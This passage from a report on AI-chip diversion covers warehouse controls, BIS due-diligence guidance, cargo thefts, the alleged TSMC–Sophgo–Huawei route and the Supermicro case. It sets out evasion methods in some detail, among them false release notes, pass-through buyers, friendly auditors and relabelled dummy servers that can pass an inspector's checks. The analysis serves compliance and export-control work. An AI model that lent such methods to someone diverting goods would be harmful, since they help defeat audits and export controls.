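Separation of duties means that the person who enters an order cannot also approve it and dispatch the goods. This is meant to stop one employee from inventing a customer and shipping to it. The Joint Interpretation Library recommends that sites separate starting an action from authorising it, and consider collusion when they design their controls. Where a site cannot easily separate the jobs, it can use monitoring, audit trails and closer supervision instead.

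Requiring a second person to approve each release works only if the approver checks something other than the request. A manager who approves fifty releases a day by reading what the requester typed adds a second name to each record without checking whether the request is accurate. Seniority can also weaken this control, because a director who vouches for a customer may outrank the compliance officer responsible for questioning that assurance.

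Two-person release is stricter. For its most sensitive material, the Joint Interpretation Library recommends that two authorised people be present for all access and every action. This makes it hard for one of them to slip an extra chip into a box, but it doesn't protect against the two agreeing to share the proceeds, which may be large for accelerators.

Both controls also depend on knowing who approved what. The 2023 TAPA standard requires individual user accounts on the warehouse's information systems only in an optional section on cybersecurity, and DQS notes that the cybersecurity clauses are still optional in the 2026 version. So in principle, a warehouse could be certified while several people shared a login to the system that issues its release notes.

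Insider-threat research gives some reason to worry more about approvals than break-ins. Carnegie Mellon University's CERT programme has collected insider cases since 2001, and its 2012 guide drew on more than 700 of them. In the fraud cases, insiders mostly misused access they already had for their jobs. But the collection covers computer crimes, including sabotage and theft of intellectual property, so it does not measure how often staff divert hardware.

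### Counting stock and destroying scrap

In a cycle count, staff count a few shelves at a time throughout the year instead of the whole warehouse once a year. This should reveal a missing unit within weeks or months if the stock record is right and the counters do not also handle the goods. Counters also have to know what is in the boxes, which is harder if someone has substituted dummy servers, as prosecutors allege in the Supermicro case.

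TAPA requires a piece count of goods as they arrive and leave. This catches a box that goes missing during loading, but it covers only that shipment and does not show how many boxes should still be on the shelf.

TAPA's 2023 minimums require warehouses to keep 30 days of video and 90 days of door records. If a warehouse keeps only the minimum and staff count a shelf once a quarter, they may discover a missing server two months after it left, when the video is gone but the door records remain. DQS lists short video retention and blind spots around loading docks as common failings in older warehouses.

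Scrap needs to be counted separately, since some rejects still work. The Joint Interpretation Library treats rejects and scrap as assets at every stage of production, and recommends a destruction process in which every piece can be accounted for. In its example, a rolling mill shreds wafers, dies and packaged chips until each edge of every die has three cuts, while cameras record the process.

Witnessed destruction should stop someone from recording a working chip as destroyed and then selling it. The witness has to check the serial numbers before the chips go into the mill, because nobody can read them afterwards and a video of shredded silicon doesn't show which chips went in.

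### Gates, seals and staff checks

An accelerator module can fit in a rucksack, but a server with eight of them can weigh more than 100 kilograms and usually leaves on a vehicle. Searching people as they leave is therefore useful mainly against theft of individual parts. TAPA requires a written procedure for these searches where local law allows them, though the warehouse operator can generally decide when to search. It also requires any rubbish bags to be see-through and cameras to cover the main bins.

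For vehicles, the main worry is a fraudulent pick-up, in which a driver with convincing papers collects someone else's cargo. TAPA requires that, before loading, staff check the driver's identity, the collection documents and any details of the collection that the owner of the goods sent in advance. Air Freight News (2025) reported that TAPA's American branch added a standard in July 2025 for freight brokers, who arrange transport without owning trucks. These measures assume that whoever sent the collection instructions is honest. If the owner's sales manager is diverting the goods, the driver will match the instructions and the warehouse will hand over the goods.

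Tamper-evident seals protect the load between the gate and the customer. TAPA normally requires them on direct shipments, and the driver normally may not attach or remove them. It does not require them on journeys with several stops. The Joint Interpretation Library suggests also sending the recipient the seal numbers, piece count, route and driver's name, so that the recipient can check the load on arrival. An intact seal shows that nobody has opened the load since it was sealed, but a diverted load can also have an intact seal.

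Staff vetting aims to keep people with a record of theft or fraud away from the goods. TAPA requires checks on past employment and criminal history, including for agency workers. DQS reports that managing contractors has historically been the most common problem found in TAPA audits. Vetting relies on past conduct, so it is little use against a trusted employee with no such record. It is also mainly a check on new staff, and some of the people with the most power over sales may have been there since the company began.

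Access logs record who entered which area and when. They help investigators after a loss and can reveal someone entering a store at odd hours, but they reveal much less about someone who enters the store every day for work. TAPA requires someone to review the logs at least every three months.

### How a false release can escape a stock count

A release note is evidence that someone authorised a movement, but not that the reason for the movement was true.

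Suppose a warehouse holds 120 servers. Customers have ordered 100 of them, and the other 20 are surplus from a cancelled order. During the month the warehouse ships the customers' orders, and one server is diverted. The table compares three ways this could happen: a worker takes a surplus server without any paperwork, a manager releases a surplus server as a fictitious "warranty replacement", or a manager sends one customer's server to a different address.

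| | Surplus server, no release note | Surplus server, false release note | Customer's server, wrong address |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left in stock, according to the record | 20 | 19 | 20 |
| Left on the shelf | 19 | 19 | 20 |
| Units released | 100 | 101 | 100 |
| Deliveries that the 100 orders' customers confirm | 100 | 100 | 99 |
| What reveals the problem | Cycle count | Comparison of releases with orders and deliveries | Customer's complaint |

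The false release of a surplus server is the hardest of the three to notice. The release note takes the server off the stock record when the server leaves the shelf, so the record lists 19 servers and a cycle count finds 19. No customer was waiting for the server, so none complains.

Comparing the releases with an independent count, the number of deliveries that customers confirm, would reveal the extra release. Someone outside the warehouse has to get the customer list from the finance department and ask the customers what they received. Calling the telephone number on the release note would be useless if the manager had supplied it. The 101 releases would match only 100 confirmed deliveries, and the manager would have to explain the difference. If the extra release were a real warranty replacement, the service department should have a record of the fault report and often of a broken server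 coming back.

In practice, warehouses also release goods for loans, repairs and transfers to other sites, so releases will normally outnumber sales. If there were 30 such movements in the month, an auditor would have to look for evidence behind each one. This is tedious but possible, and the auditor could start with the most valuable items.

The comparison fails if the surplus server goes to a pass-through company that pays for it. There would then be 101 orders, 101 invoices, 101 releases and 101 signed delivery receipts. The seller's records would all agree, and they would be accurate except about who would use the server. To discover the diversion, the seller would need to know more about the buyer.

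### BIS's warning signs

BIS set out how sellers should investigate buyers in BIS's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), which it issued on 13 May 2025. The guidance contains eleven "red flags", which the table groups by subject:

| Subject | Warning signs |
|---|---|
| Past purchases | The customer received no advanced AI chips before October 2022, or has received significantly more since then |
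| Address | It is a home, and the order is too big for personal use; it is a virtual office, law office or shipping company; it matches or resembles that of a party on a US restricted list |
| Identity | The company has little online presence, or its website differs suspiciously between languages; its headquarters, its parent's location or the installation address is unclear |
| Line of business | The recipient is, say, a freight forwarder or a bank, with no obvious need for so many chips |
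| Destination | The buyer's address is in a country that requires a licence |
| Data centre | The site cannot confirm that it has enough power, cooling or space |
| Cloud services | The provider cannot confirm that its users have no headquarters in China |

The purchase history of many honest customers will look suspicious, because much of the AI cloud industry has grown up since October 2022. The questions about power and cooling seem more useful, because a building needs a large electricity supply to run hundreds of AI servers, and that is harder to fake than a website.

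BIS also lists seven steps for dealing with new customers and cloud providers. The seller should check when the customer was incorporated, who owns it and whether its business fits the order. It should tell the customer about the export rules and obtain an end-user statement. The data centre should confirm in writing that the user may operate there and that the site can run the servers. BIS considers it best practice to visit the data centre or send an independent auditor.

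The last step is to give extra scrutiny to data centres that can run 10 megawatts or more of AI servers. A server with eight H100s draws about 10 kilowatts at full load, so the 750 servers in the alleged Thai order would need around 7.5 megawatts before cooling. A data centre just big enough for a $170 million order could therefore fall below BIS's threshold.

BIS suggests that the end-user statement include the delivery and installation addresses, the headquarters of the user and its parent, and whether the customer will use, stock or resell the goods. Customers who say they will resell the goods should name the next buyer. Sellers should look for inconsistencies, such as a phone number from the wrong country. It may also be a warning sign if a customer is unwilling to answer.

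These checks would hinder an outside smuggler. But all eleven warning signs are about customers, recipients and data centres rather than the seller's own staff. The seven steps don't include having someone other than the salesperson investigate the buyer. An insider in sales could learn which answers the compliance team expects and help the buyer give them. Site visits and outside auditors are the parts of the guidance most likely to catch this, provided the insider doesn't arrange the visit.

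The list is advice, so skipping a step does not in itself break the law. But the law forbids sellers to proceed when they know that a violation is about to occur, and BIS warns exporters not to "self-blind" to avoid needing a licence. According to a law firm quoted in Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Chip Guidance Signals Aggressive Enforcement on the Way Law Firms Say* (2025), a BIS official told an industry panel that the agency planned larger penalties where exporters had missed red flags or done too little checking.

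### Later rules on due diligence

BIS has added to this advice since May 2025, and some of the additions are binding. The January 2026 rule on licences for H200-class chips (Federal Register, 2026) requires the final recipient to screen its own customers to prevent unauthorised remote access. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed that Chinese-owned companies abroad still need a licence, so an exporter that checks only the name and address of a Singapore subsidiary may miss the Chinese ownership that makes a licence necessary.

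The November rule, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), goes further by requiring data centres, foreign foundries and chip exporters to carry out "robust due diligence" on their customers, including indirect ownership by people in China and other countries under US arms embargoes. Checks on chips leaving the seller's site cannot anticipate later changes in how a data centre uses them. Morrison Foerster explain that the new control also applies to such changes, even if the current holder had no part in the original sale.

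BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) has set separate procedures for foundries and packaging companies since January 2025. These companies generally have to presume that a designer's advanced processors are restricted data-centre chips unless the designer is on BIS's approved or authorised lists. They can overcome that presumption in several ways, but the November rule removes some of them for designers that are based in certain countries or have parent companies there. These checks matter because a foundry that accepts a false description of a chip can release thousands of dies with their paperwork in order.

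Chen (2026), in *Supermicro smuggling probes reportedly push Nvidia to tighten AI server checks further*, reported in July that Nvidia was also tightening its own checks on AI servers in response to the investigations. The Commerce Department is emphasising enforcement and engaging less with industry, according to Powers (2026), in *Mind the Gap*. Exporters may therefore have to learn from penalty cases what BIS means by "robust".

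## Recorded thefts of AI hardware and chips made for a false customer

The English-language press does not seem to have reported any confirmed case of an employee stealing surplus accelerators from a foundry, packager, assembler or warehouse. If such thefts were happening, the police would probably have caught a few of the thieves by now. But most of the factories are in East Asia, and a theft from a Taiwanese or Korean plant might appear only in a local newspaper or court file.

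Chip-company staff have also been accused of offences other than taking chips from storage. Taiwanese prosecutors have pursued TSMC employees over stolen trade secrets, and Taiwanese authorities detained an Nvidia employee over alleged forgery and breach of trust in server sales, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia employee implicated in escalating AI GPU smuggling scandal*.

In the recorded thefts, either employees stole non-AI hardware or thieves stole AI hardware from warehouses and trucks. In the largest known loss of control over AI chips at a factory, TSMC made the chips for a paying customer, and they ended up in Huawei's products without any theft.

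### Employees who took other hardware

The Star's *IT director stole more than 140 Apple laptops* (2024) describes a senior director at a company in Redwood City, California, whose job included buying laptops for the staff. Federal prosecutors said he sold at least 141 of them for cash between 2019 and 2023, costing the company more than half a million dollars. He pleaded guilty in January 2024 to conspiring to transport stolen property out of California.

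That is only about three laptops a month. Company laptops are supposed to leave the storeroom, so a missing one may go unnoticed until someone checks which employee has it. Accelerators sent out as loans or warranty replacements could be overlooked in the same way, but they are worth far more. At the price Huang quoted for a B200, half a million dollars would buy about 15 chips, or two servers' worth.

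A US Customs supervisor allegedly took Core i7 processors, memory and hard drives out of Homeland Security computers, replaced them with inferior parts and sold the originals through the retailer Newegg. Tom's Hardware's *US Customs supervisor busted for stealing Core i7 CPUs* puts the damage at $105,800. A stock count would have found no computers missing. Someone would have had to open or test the machines to notice the swap.

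The closest case to a diversion of surplus comes from South Korea, though it involved analogue-to-digital converters rather than AI chips. According to Tom's Hardware's *Chip smuggling operation that sent 53,000 banned American chips to China*, a firm identified only as "Company A" bought more American chips from official distributors than its business needed between August 2020 and August 2023. It smuggled the surplus, 53,000 chips worth $11.6 million, to China on 144 flights without declaring them to customs. Korean customs uncovered the scheme months after it had reportedly ended, and prosecutors charged all the company's executives.

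Company A was a real customer that could use some of the chips, and only its own staff knew how many it needed, so it didn't have to forge an order or falsify a stock count at the distributors. A server maker could in principle over-order accelerators in the same way, but this would probably be harder because Nvidia cannot fill all its orders and has reason to question a customer that asks for more than it can use.

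### Hijacked and stolen loads

There is much more evidence of people stealing AI hardware from warehouses and trucks. In December 2024, thieves took more than $7 million of Nvidia chips from a California warehouse, one day before the chips were due at a Supermicro site in San Jose (Rogelberg, 2026, *Thieves stole an Nvidia-branded truck filled with just 20,000 pounds of sand*). Police have linked a Southern California crew to $22 million of technology thefts over five years, apparently including this one, according to a summary of local reporting in Briefly's *As Bay Area tech companies rake in billions*. Goods often spend only a few days in this kind of warehouse, so a burglar could easily arrive on the last day by chance, though the timing might also suggest a tip from an insider.

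The thefts grew in 2026. NBC News counted about two dozen thefts of data-centre components in the United States since 2025, and its sources put the losses since June 2026 at more than $100 million. Wilkins (2026), in *Thieves Are Making a Fortune Heisting AI Data Center Equipment*, and Tom's Hardware's *Data center gear is being hijacked in transit* draw on NBC's report. TechSpot's *Cargo thieves are staging car crashes to steal AI data center hardware* (2026) covers earlier incidents, and Tom's Hardware's *Six pallets of Nvidia GPUs worth $11.4 million stolen in California* describes one from November. The table lists the main losses.

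| Date | Place | Goods | Reported value | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | California warehouse | Nvidia chips | Over $7 million | Rogelberg |
| July 2025 | Reno, Nevada | Semiconductors and Apple products | $15 million | Tom's Hardware |
| April 2026 | Between Mississippi and Texas | 34,560 optical transceiver cables and 96 switch modules | Not given | TechSpot |
| June 2026 | Near the Mojave Desert | Data-centre equipment | $13 million | Tom's Hardware |
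| 2026 | Reno, Nevada | Data-centre equipment | $38 million | Tom's Hardware |
| 2026 | On the way to Texas | Server rack | $10 million | Wilkins |
| November 2026 | California | Six pallets of Nvidia GPUs | $11.4 million | Tom's Hardware |

Only the December 2024 and November 2026 entries definitely involve Nvidia chips, though the server rack probably contained accelerators too. The November load was worth $1.9 million a pallet, which suggests data-centre hardware rather than gaming cards. By comparison, the eight pallets of Meta network switches that the California Highway Patrol recovered in June were worth about $69,000 a pallet.

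Thieves have used both fraud and force. RNTF's *Highway thieves are spoofing GPS to steal millions in data center-bound cargo* (2026), which reproduces part of an Ars Technica article, reports that some thieves break into the online accounts of freight brokers and trucking companies and use them to win real delivery jobs. The driver may be an accomplice with a fake licence or someone who doesn't know about the scheme. In one of the largest thefts, someone also sent false coordinates from the load's tracker.

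The November theft looks like this kind of fraud, because the thieves passed their truck off as a food carrier's. The Californian authorities are investigating, according to Lilly (2026) in *Grand Theft Hardware As Thieves Steal $11.4M NVIDIA Chip Shipment*.

In a fraudulent pick-up, the release note can be genuine. A real customer has ordered the goods and a manager has properly authorised their release, but the wrong driver collects them. The warehouse's stock count still balances afterwards, because the goods are gone from both the records and the shelves. The theft is usually discovered within days because the customer is expecting the delivery.

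Thieves use force less often. Wilkins describes a load worth $13 million, bound for a data-centre campus in Georgia, that disappeared after another driver rammed the unmarked police car escorting it. The trailer turned up a few days later without its pallets. This is probably the Mojave theft in the table. The escort of the Texas load was also rammed, and someone interfered with that load's GPS tracker.

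### Suspicions about the drivers

TechSpot describes two hijackings in California, possibly the same two, and comes closest to alleging that an insider helped. Both trucks left Silicon Valley for Southern California, each followed by an escort car. After other drivers hit the escort cars, the trucks kept going and never arrived. By August, nobody had found the truck drivers or the equipment.

Gerardo Pachuca, a freight-security consultant and former detective, suspects that the truck drivers took part. So do J.J. Coughlin, who chairs a transport-security council, and Danny Ramon of Overhaul, a company that sells freight-monitoring software. If they are right, these were insider thefts, since a driver's job gives access to the load. But the cases are unresolved, and *Wired*, which first reported them, could not verify them because Pachuca gave too few details. Coughlin and Ramon had heard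 about the attacks from others.

The thieves must have known which trucks to follow, but they didn't necessarily learn this from an employee. Someone who has broken into a broker's account may be able to see what a load contains and when it will move. Thieves can also tell from a visible escort that a truck is worth robbing. It is reasonable to suspect inside information in several of these thefts, but nobody has publicly shown it in any of them. The suspicion falls more on drivers and freight companies than on the staff of chip or server makers.

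It is unclear where the stolen hardware goes. According to the headline of Tom's Hardware's October report, thieves are funnelling it to China, but Rogelberg notes that Epoch AI did not attribute the smuggled chips in its estimates to cargo theft. A buyer in the United States would also have uses for cheap memory and network switches.

Even if all the stolen hardware went to China, theft would be a small part of the smuggling trade. Overhaul has counted a little over $150 million in AI equipment losses since it began tracking them. In a single scheme that lasted about eight months, a Texas man and his company exported or tried to export at least $160 million of H100s and H200s, according to the Justice Department. They pleaded guilty in October 2025.

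### How TSMC came to make chips for Huawei

Huawei, the Chinese electronics company, sells AI accelerators called Ascend. It is on a US trade list that restricts it from receiving goods made with American technology, including chips from TSMC's factories in Taiwan. TSMC says it has delivered nothing to Huawei since September 2020, according to heise online's *TSMC faces billion-dollar US fine for alleged chip deliveries to Huawei*.

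Huawei allegedly got around the restriction through Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer. Micree Zhan founded Sophgo in 2019, according to Data Center Dynamics, and it has ties to Bitmain, a large maker of cryptocurrency-mining machines. Sophgo was a believable customer for TSMC because a chip designer has good reason to order chips from a foundry, whereas the fake property company in Tampa had no obvious need for 400 A100s.

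TechSpot, citing Reuters, reports that after sanctions stopped Huawei from working with TSMC, Huawei allegedly gave its design to Sophgo. Sophgo then allegedly passed the design to TSMC, which made the dies. Reuters attributed its account to two unnamed people familiar with the matter.

Estimates of how many dies TSMC made have grown. Data Center Dynamics reported in October 2024 that TSMC had shipped "hundreds of thousands" of chips to Sophgo. By April 2025 the figure was nearly three million chips that matched Sophgo's order and likely ended up with Huawei, according to *TSMC Could Face $1B or More Fine From US Probe, Sources Say* (2025), a Reuters story carried by Claims Journal. The larger number appears to be an outside estimate and includes every chip of the matching design, so it is probably only a rough guide.

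The scheme came to light when the research firm TechInsights took apart an Ascend 910B, then one of Huawei's best accelerators, and found TSMC silicon inside. Earlier reports had said that SMIC, a Chinese foundry, made the chip, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC halts Ascend 910B shipments*. Evertiq reported that after the discovery, TSMC informed the American and Taiwanese governments and stopped supplying Sophgo.

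Sophgo denies the allegation and says it has no direct business links with Huawei. It sent TSMC a report of an internal investigation, which it says clears the company. Huawei denied ever bringing the 910B to market, though TechInsights evidently had one and took it apart.

A year later, Bloomberg's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025) reported that TechInsights had found TSMC-made dies in several samples of the next model, the Ascend 910C. The samples also contained parts from Samsung and SK Hynix, including an older type of high-bandwidth memory. A memory shortage would limit what a thief could do with hidden Blackwell dies, but Huawei evidently had enough older memory to use at least some of its TSMC dies.

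### The US investigation

At first the Commerce Department did not seem to be focusing on TSMC, which had reported the problem itself. Data Center Dynamics noted that earlier reports did not suggest TSMC had broken the rules wilfully or maliciously. In January 2025 the US government put Sophgo on a trade blacklist, according to Verdict.

By April 2025 Reuters was reporting that TSMC itself could face a penalty of $1 billion or more. The law allows a fine of up to twice the value of the transactions, so a $1 billion fine would require at least $500 million in sales. Across three million dies, that is about $170 each, which seems plausible for bare silicon without memory or packaging and is a tiny fraction of the price of a finished accelerator.

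Cao (2025) noted in *TSMC Could Face $1B or More Fine From US Investigation* that it was unclear how or when the matter would end. No penalty or settlement appears to have become public by early December 2026, more than two years after the discovery. The investigation may still be open, or the government may have dropped it quietly.

### Why a stock count would not have caught it

Sophgo ordered and paid for the dies, so TSMC's records of wafers, good dies, invoices and deliveries could all have matched. As with other diverted sales, the failure was in checking the customer.

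Ordering chips openly is also a far easier way to get them in bulk than hiding part of a foundry's output. In the earlier example, a foundry that understated its yield by one percentage point could hide 600 dies in 1,000 wafers. Hiding three million dies that way would take five million wafers. At the example's 42 good dies per wafer, a customer that ordered three million dies would need only about 71,000 wafers.

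There is no public evidence that anyone at TSMC knew where the dies were going. A sales manager who knew could have helped by vouching for Sophgo, but the scheme as reported could have worked without that help. Even a very large diversion therefore isn't proof that someone inside the seller was involved.

Unlike a server maker, a foundry can examine the product as well as the buyer, because it has the customer's design files and knows the die's size and manufacturing process. Even if Sophgo's ownership papers had been in order, the foundry should have asked why Sophgo wanted so many large processor dies suited to AI work.

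The January 2025 due-diligence rule for foundries presumes that an advanced processor is restricted until someone shows otherwise. Enforcement has apparently been a problem. In August 2026 a House member was still calling on the government to enforce the customer checks, according to Tom's Hardware's *US lawmaker wants gov't to enforce regulation*.

Under the stricter November 2026 rule, foundries can no longer assume that a chip performs as the customer's specifications say, according to *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers* (Morales, 2026). TSMC has reportedly paused some shipments while Chinese designers show that their chips comply. The pause affects chips made with 16- and 14-nanometre processes, which are about a decade old, and could disrupt supplies for phones, televisions and cars. Stricter checks would have made Sophgo's alleged deception harder, but they also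 delay many honest customers.

### Gaps in the theft records

Companies have good reasons to keep thefts quiet. Publicity can alarm customers, and other thieves can learn from it which routes are worth watching. A company of Nvidia's size probably doesn't have to disclose a $10 million loss to investors. If an employee is responsible, the employer may prefer to fire them rather than go to trial, which leaves no court record.

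Many of the published figures come from companies that benefit commercially from alarming numbers. Overhaul sells freight monitoring, and Verisk CargoNet, which tracks cargo theft, belongs to a risk-management business. Even so, they probably know more about these crimes than anyone outside the police. Much of the press coverage also relies on the same NBC and *Wired* reports, so half a dozen articles may contain only two sets of interviews.

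Overhaul's $150 million total covers "AI equipment," which can include copper wire and cooling systems, so it does not measure chip theft alone. The value of stolen goods can also rise while the number of thefts falls. In one recent quarter, CargoNet recorded 26 percent fewer cargo thefts of all kinds than a year earlier, but the value of the stolen goods more than doubled, so the average theft was worth at least 2.7 times as much. For all of 2025, CargoNet put American cargo theft at $725 million, according to Fortune (2026).

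Some valuations are hard to check. The $10 million figure for the single rack stolen on its way to Texas seems high, because at Huang's price for the B200, the 72 accelerators in a Blackwell rack would cost less than $3 million. The rack may have been a newer and more expensive model, or the load may have contained more than one rack.

Small thefts are the most likely to be missing from the records. Testimony to the Senate Judiciary Committee (2025) on cargo crime described thieves who take a little freight at a time, often over long periods, which helps them avoid detection for much longer. An employee who took one surplus accelerator a month would fit this pattern. The lack of recorded cases is therefore better evidence against large employee thefts than against small ones.

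## The United States case against Supermicro insiders

The most detailed public account of insiders diverting AI chips comes from a criminal case in Manhattan. On 19 March 2026 prosecutors unsealed an indictment against three people linked to the Californian server maker Supermicro. Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw co-founded the company in 1993, joined its board in 2023 and was its senior vice president for business development. Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang worked in its Taiwan office. Prosecutors call him a general manager, but Supermicro called him a sales manager in *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026). Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun was an outside broker whom prosecutors call a "fixer".

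The government charged all three with conspiring to violate export-control law, to smuggle goods out of the country and to defraud the United States. The export charge carries up to 20 years in prison and the others up to five years each. Sun pleaded guilty in October. Liaw has pleaded not guilty and Chang is a fugitive, so the claims against the two Supermicro employees are still allegations. Prosecutors make the same point in a footnote to the announcement of the charges by the U.S. Department of Justice's New York office, *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*.

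### The alleged route to China

The department's Washington office published its own version, the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*. According to both, the scheme worked like this:

1. Liaw and Chang, who worked with brokers for Chinese customers, told executives at a company in Southeast Asia to order servers from Supermicro as if for its own use. Prosecutors call this pass-through company "Company-1".
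2. The defendants and Company-1's executives prepared false records naming Company-1 as the end user, so that Supermicro would approve the allocation.
3. Supermicro, which often assembled the servers in the United States, shipped them to its own facilities in Taiwan and then delivered them to Company-1 elsewhere in the region.
4. A logistics company repacked the servers in unmarked boxes.
5. The boxes went to buyers in China, although nobody had a licence to send them there.

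The false records would have helped the defendants by reassuring the compliance staff and by helping Company-1 get an allocation, which is a share of scarce stock that a seller sets aside for one customer. The indictment covers servers with Nvidia's H100, H200 and B200 chips.

As in other diverted sales, the shipping papers could have been accurate until Company-1 took delivery. The unmarked boxes came after the servers had left Supermicro's possession.

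Company-1 also paid for its orders, and the payments passed through banks in New York, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), which is based closely on the indictment. This probably helps explain why prosecutors in Manhattan are handling a case against people from California and Taiwan.

### Purchases of $2.5 billion and diversions of $510 million

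News reports often call this a $2.5 billion smuggling scheme. That figure is the approximate value of the servers Company-1 allegedly bought at the defendants' direction in 2024 and 2025.

The most specific figure for diversion is much smaller. Prosecutors say that servers worth at least $510 million went to China between late April and mid-May 2025. They give no total for the two years in their March announcements. But they accuse the defendants of conspiring to divert "billions of dollars' worth" of servers, so they evidently think that most of Company-1's purchases ended up in China. The $2.5 billion is still better treated as a rough upper limit on what Company-1 passed on.

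Even $510 million is a large amount for about three weeks. Company-1 brought in about $99.7 million in the whole fourth quarter of fiscal 2024, when it ranked as Supermicro's eleventh most profitable customer, according to CRN's *Supermicro Co-Founder, Two Others Charged In Alleged Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Operation*. The AI Diffusion Rule may explain the rush, since exporters were due to comply with it from 15 May 2025 and could not be sure that the government would drop it. Prosecutors did not give this as a motive in their March announcements.

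They did not give a number of servers either. At $227,000 each, the average price in the alleged Thai order, $510 million would buy about 2,200 servers, or roughly 18,000 accelerators at eight per server. Servers with B200s cost more, so the real number may be lower. In the Washington announcement, an FBI official refers to "hundreds of servers", but the New York version of the quotation says "significant quantities". If the number was in the hundreds, the servers in the $510 million batch cost more than half a million dollars each. Prosecutors also allege that thousands of dummies were staged to stand in for the real servers, which would be odd if there were only hundreds of them to replace.

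### Pressure on the compliance team

As Company-1 bought more, Supermicro's compliance staff became suspicious, put holds on its shipments and began audits. Liaw and Chang allegedly worked to get the holds removed. When the staff asked about Company-1's business, the defendants allegedly used encrypted messaging apps to exchange drafts of false answers. They also pressed some members of the compliance team to authorise shipments, according to passages of the indictment that CRN quotes.

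Prosecutors accuse Chang of interfering with the audits more directly. They say he worked with Company-1's executives to control what auditors could see and arranged for a "friendly" auditor. They also say he helped produce false leases that made it look as though Company-1 had enough data-centre space for all the servers it was buying.

The leases suggest that someone at Supermicro had sensibly asked about data centres. BIS recommended similar questions on 13 May 2025, around the time that the $510 million run of shipments ended. But a lease is weak evidence, because it shows at most that a company is allowed to occupy a building. Electricity bills, or a letter that the auditor obtained directly from the power company, would have been harder to fake, but a friendly auditor might not have asked for them.

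### Dummy servers and moved labels

In August 2025 Supermicro audited the servers that Company-1 was supposed to be storing. Prosecutors say that the real servers had already gone to China and that the defendants and their associates had filled the storage sites with thousands of non-working replicas. The Justice Department has published photographs of some of the replicas in a warehouse that Company-1 rented.

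Some of the same dummies allegedly appeared again in December 2025, when the Commerce Department came for a post-shipment verification, a visit to check that exported goods are where the exporter said they would be. Before the visit, Sun and another broker allegedly unpacked the dummies, used a hair dryer to remove and attach labels and serial-number stickers on both the boxes and the dummies, and then packed the dummies in Supermicro's boxes. Surveillance cameras recorded them doing it.

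According to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026), a Reuters report, prosecutors also accused Sun of making false statements to the Commerce officer during the inspection. The March announcements do not make clear whether the officer believed him, but prosecutors had the camera footage three months later.

A serial-number sticker identifies a server only if it is still attached to the right one. An inspector who arrived with a list of numbers and ticked them off could have accounted for every server without seeing a real one:

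| What the inspector does | Would a relabelled dummy pass? |
|---|---|
| Counts the boxes | Yes |
| Scans the serial number on each box | Yes |
| Opens a box and reads the number on the machine | Yes |
| Looks inside the machine for accelerators | Depends on the quality of the replica |
| Switches the machine on and checks that the accelerators work | No |

An inspector could detect dummy servers by switching on a random sample. If half the servers in a warehouse are dummies, the chance that ten picked at random will all work is only about one in a thousand. A smaller fraud is harder to catch. If one server in ten is a dummy, a test of ten would miss the fraud about 35 percent of the time, and the inspector would need to test 44 to have a 99 percent chance of finding at least one dummy. In the alleged scheme, the real servers had already left, so switching on a single machine would probably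 have been enough.

This is less convenient than scanning stickers. A warehouse may not have a suitable power supply, and its owner may object to strangers opening expensive equipment. The inspector also has to choose which servers to test, because the owner could otherwise offer only the few that work. Still, bringing a portable power supply seems a reasonable step when a warehouse is supposed to hold servers worth hundreds of millions of dollars.

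The auditors also had reason to wonder why the servers were in storage. A customer who has waited for AI servers normally wants them running, so thousands still in a warehouse months after delivery would be suspicious even if they were all genuine.

### Supermicro's response

Supermicro says that the alleged conduct broke its rules and that the company is not a defendant. On the day of the arrests it put Liaw and Chang on leave and ended its relationship with Sun. Liaw resigned from the board the next day, when the company's shares fell 33 percent, according to CFO Dive. Supermicro also made DeAnna Luna acting chief compliance officer. She had been its vice president for trade and sanctions compliance since 2024.

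A week after the arrests, the chief executive, Charles Liang, wrote to stakeholders that the defendants had deceived the company too. In April Supermicro announced that its independent directors were investigating, with help from the law firm Munger, Tolles & Olson and the consultancy AlixPartners. The review covers the conduct in the indictment and the company's wider trade-compliance programme. The directors do not seem to have published any findings by early December.

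The defendants plausibly deceived Supermicro, since they would not have needed to stage dummy servers if the company had been part of the scheme. But the company earned the revenue, and one of its own directors allegedly helped to get past its compliance checks. Its controls may have been weak even if it was deceived.

Fortune (2026) compares the alleged method with Supermicro's violation of the export rules on Iran about 20 years earlier. Another Fortune report (2026) says that trading in Supermicro's shares stopped in 2018 after the company fell out of compliance with Nasdaq's listing standards. Neither episode shows that the company knew about the alleged diversion, but after both, one might expect its board to have watched exports and internal controls closely.

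### Sun's guilty plea

Sun pleaded guilty in federal court in Manhattan on 8 October 2026. Trade publications reported the plea within days, in articles including *Super Micro case fixer pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026) and Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China*. Reuters based its report on a federal court filing, and MLex's *Supermicro consultant pleads guilty in US to role in AI server diversion* cites newly unsealed court documents.

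He pleaded guilty to four counts. Three match the charges from March, and the fourth, which concerns obstruction of justice, is new. His lawyer declined to comment.

The plea makes it much harder to argue that there was no diversion scheme, because one of the people accused of running it has admitted to conspiring to break the export rules. A conspiracy needs at least two people, but they need not include Liaw or Chang, so prosecutors will still have to prove the case against each of them. Patel (2026), in *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case*, suggests that Sun could become a cooperating witness. His testimony would matter a lot, because he could explain messages that might otherwise be ambiguous.

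### Megaspeed and the December indictment

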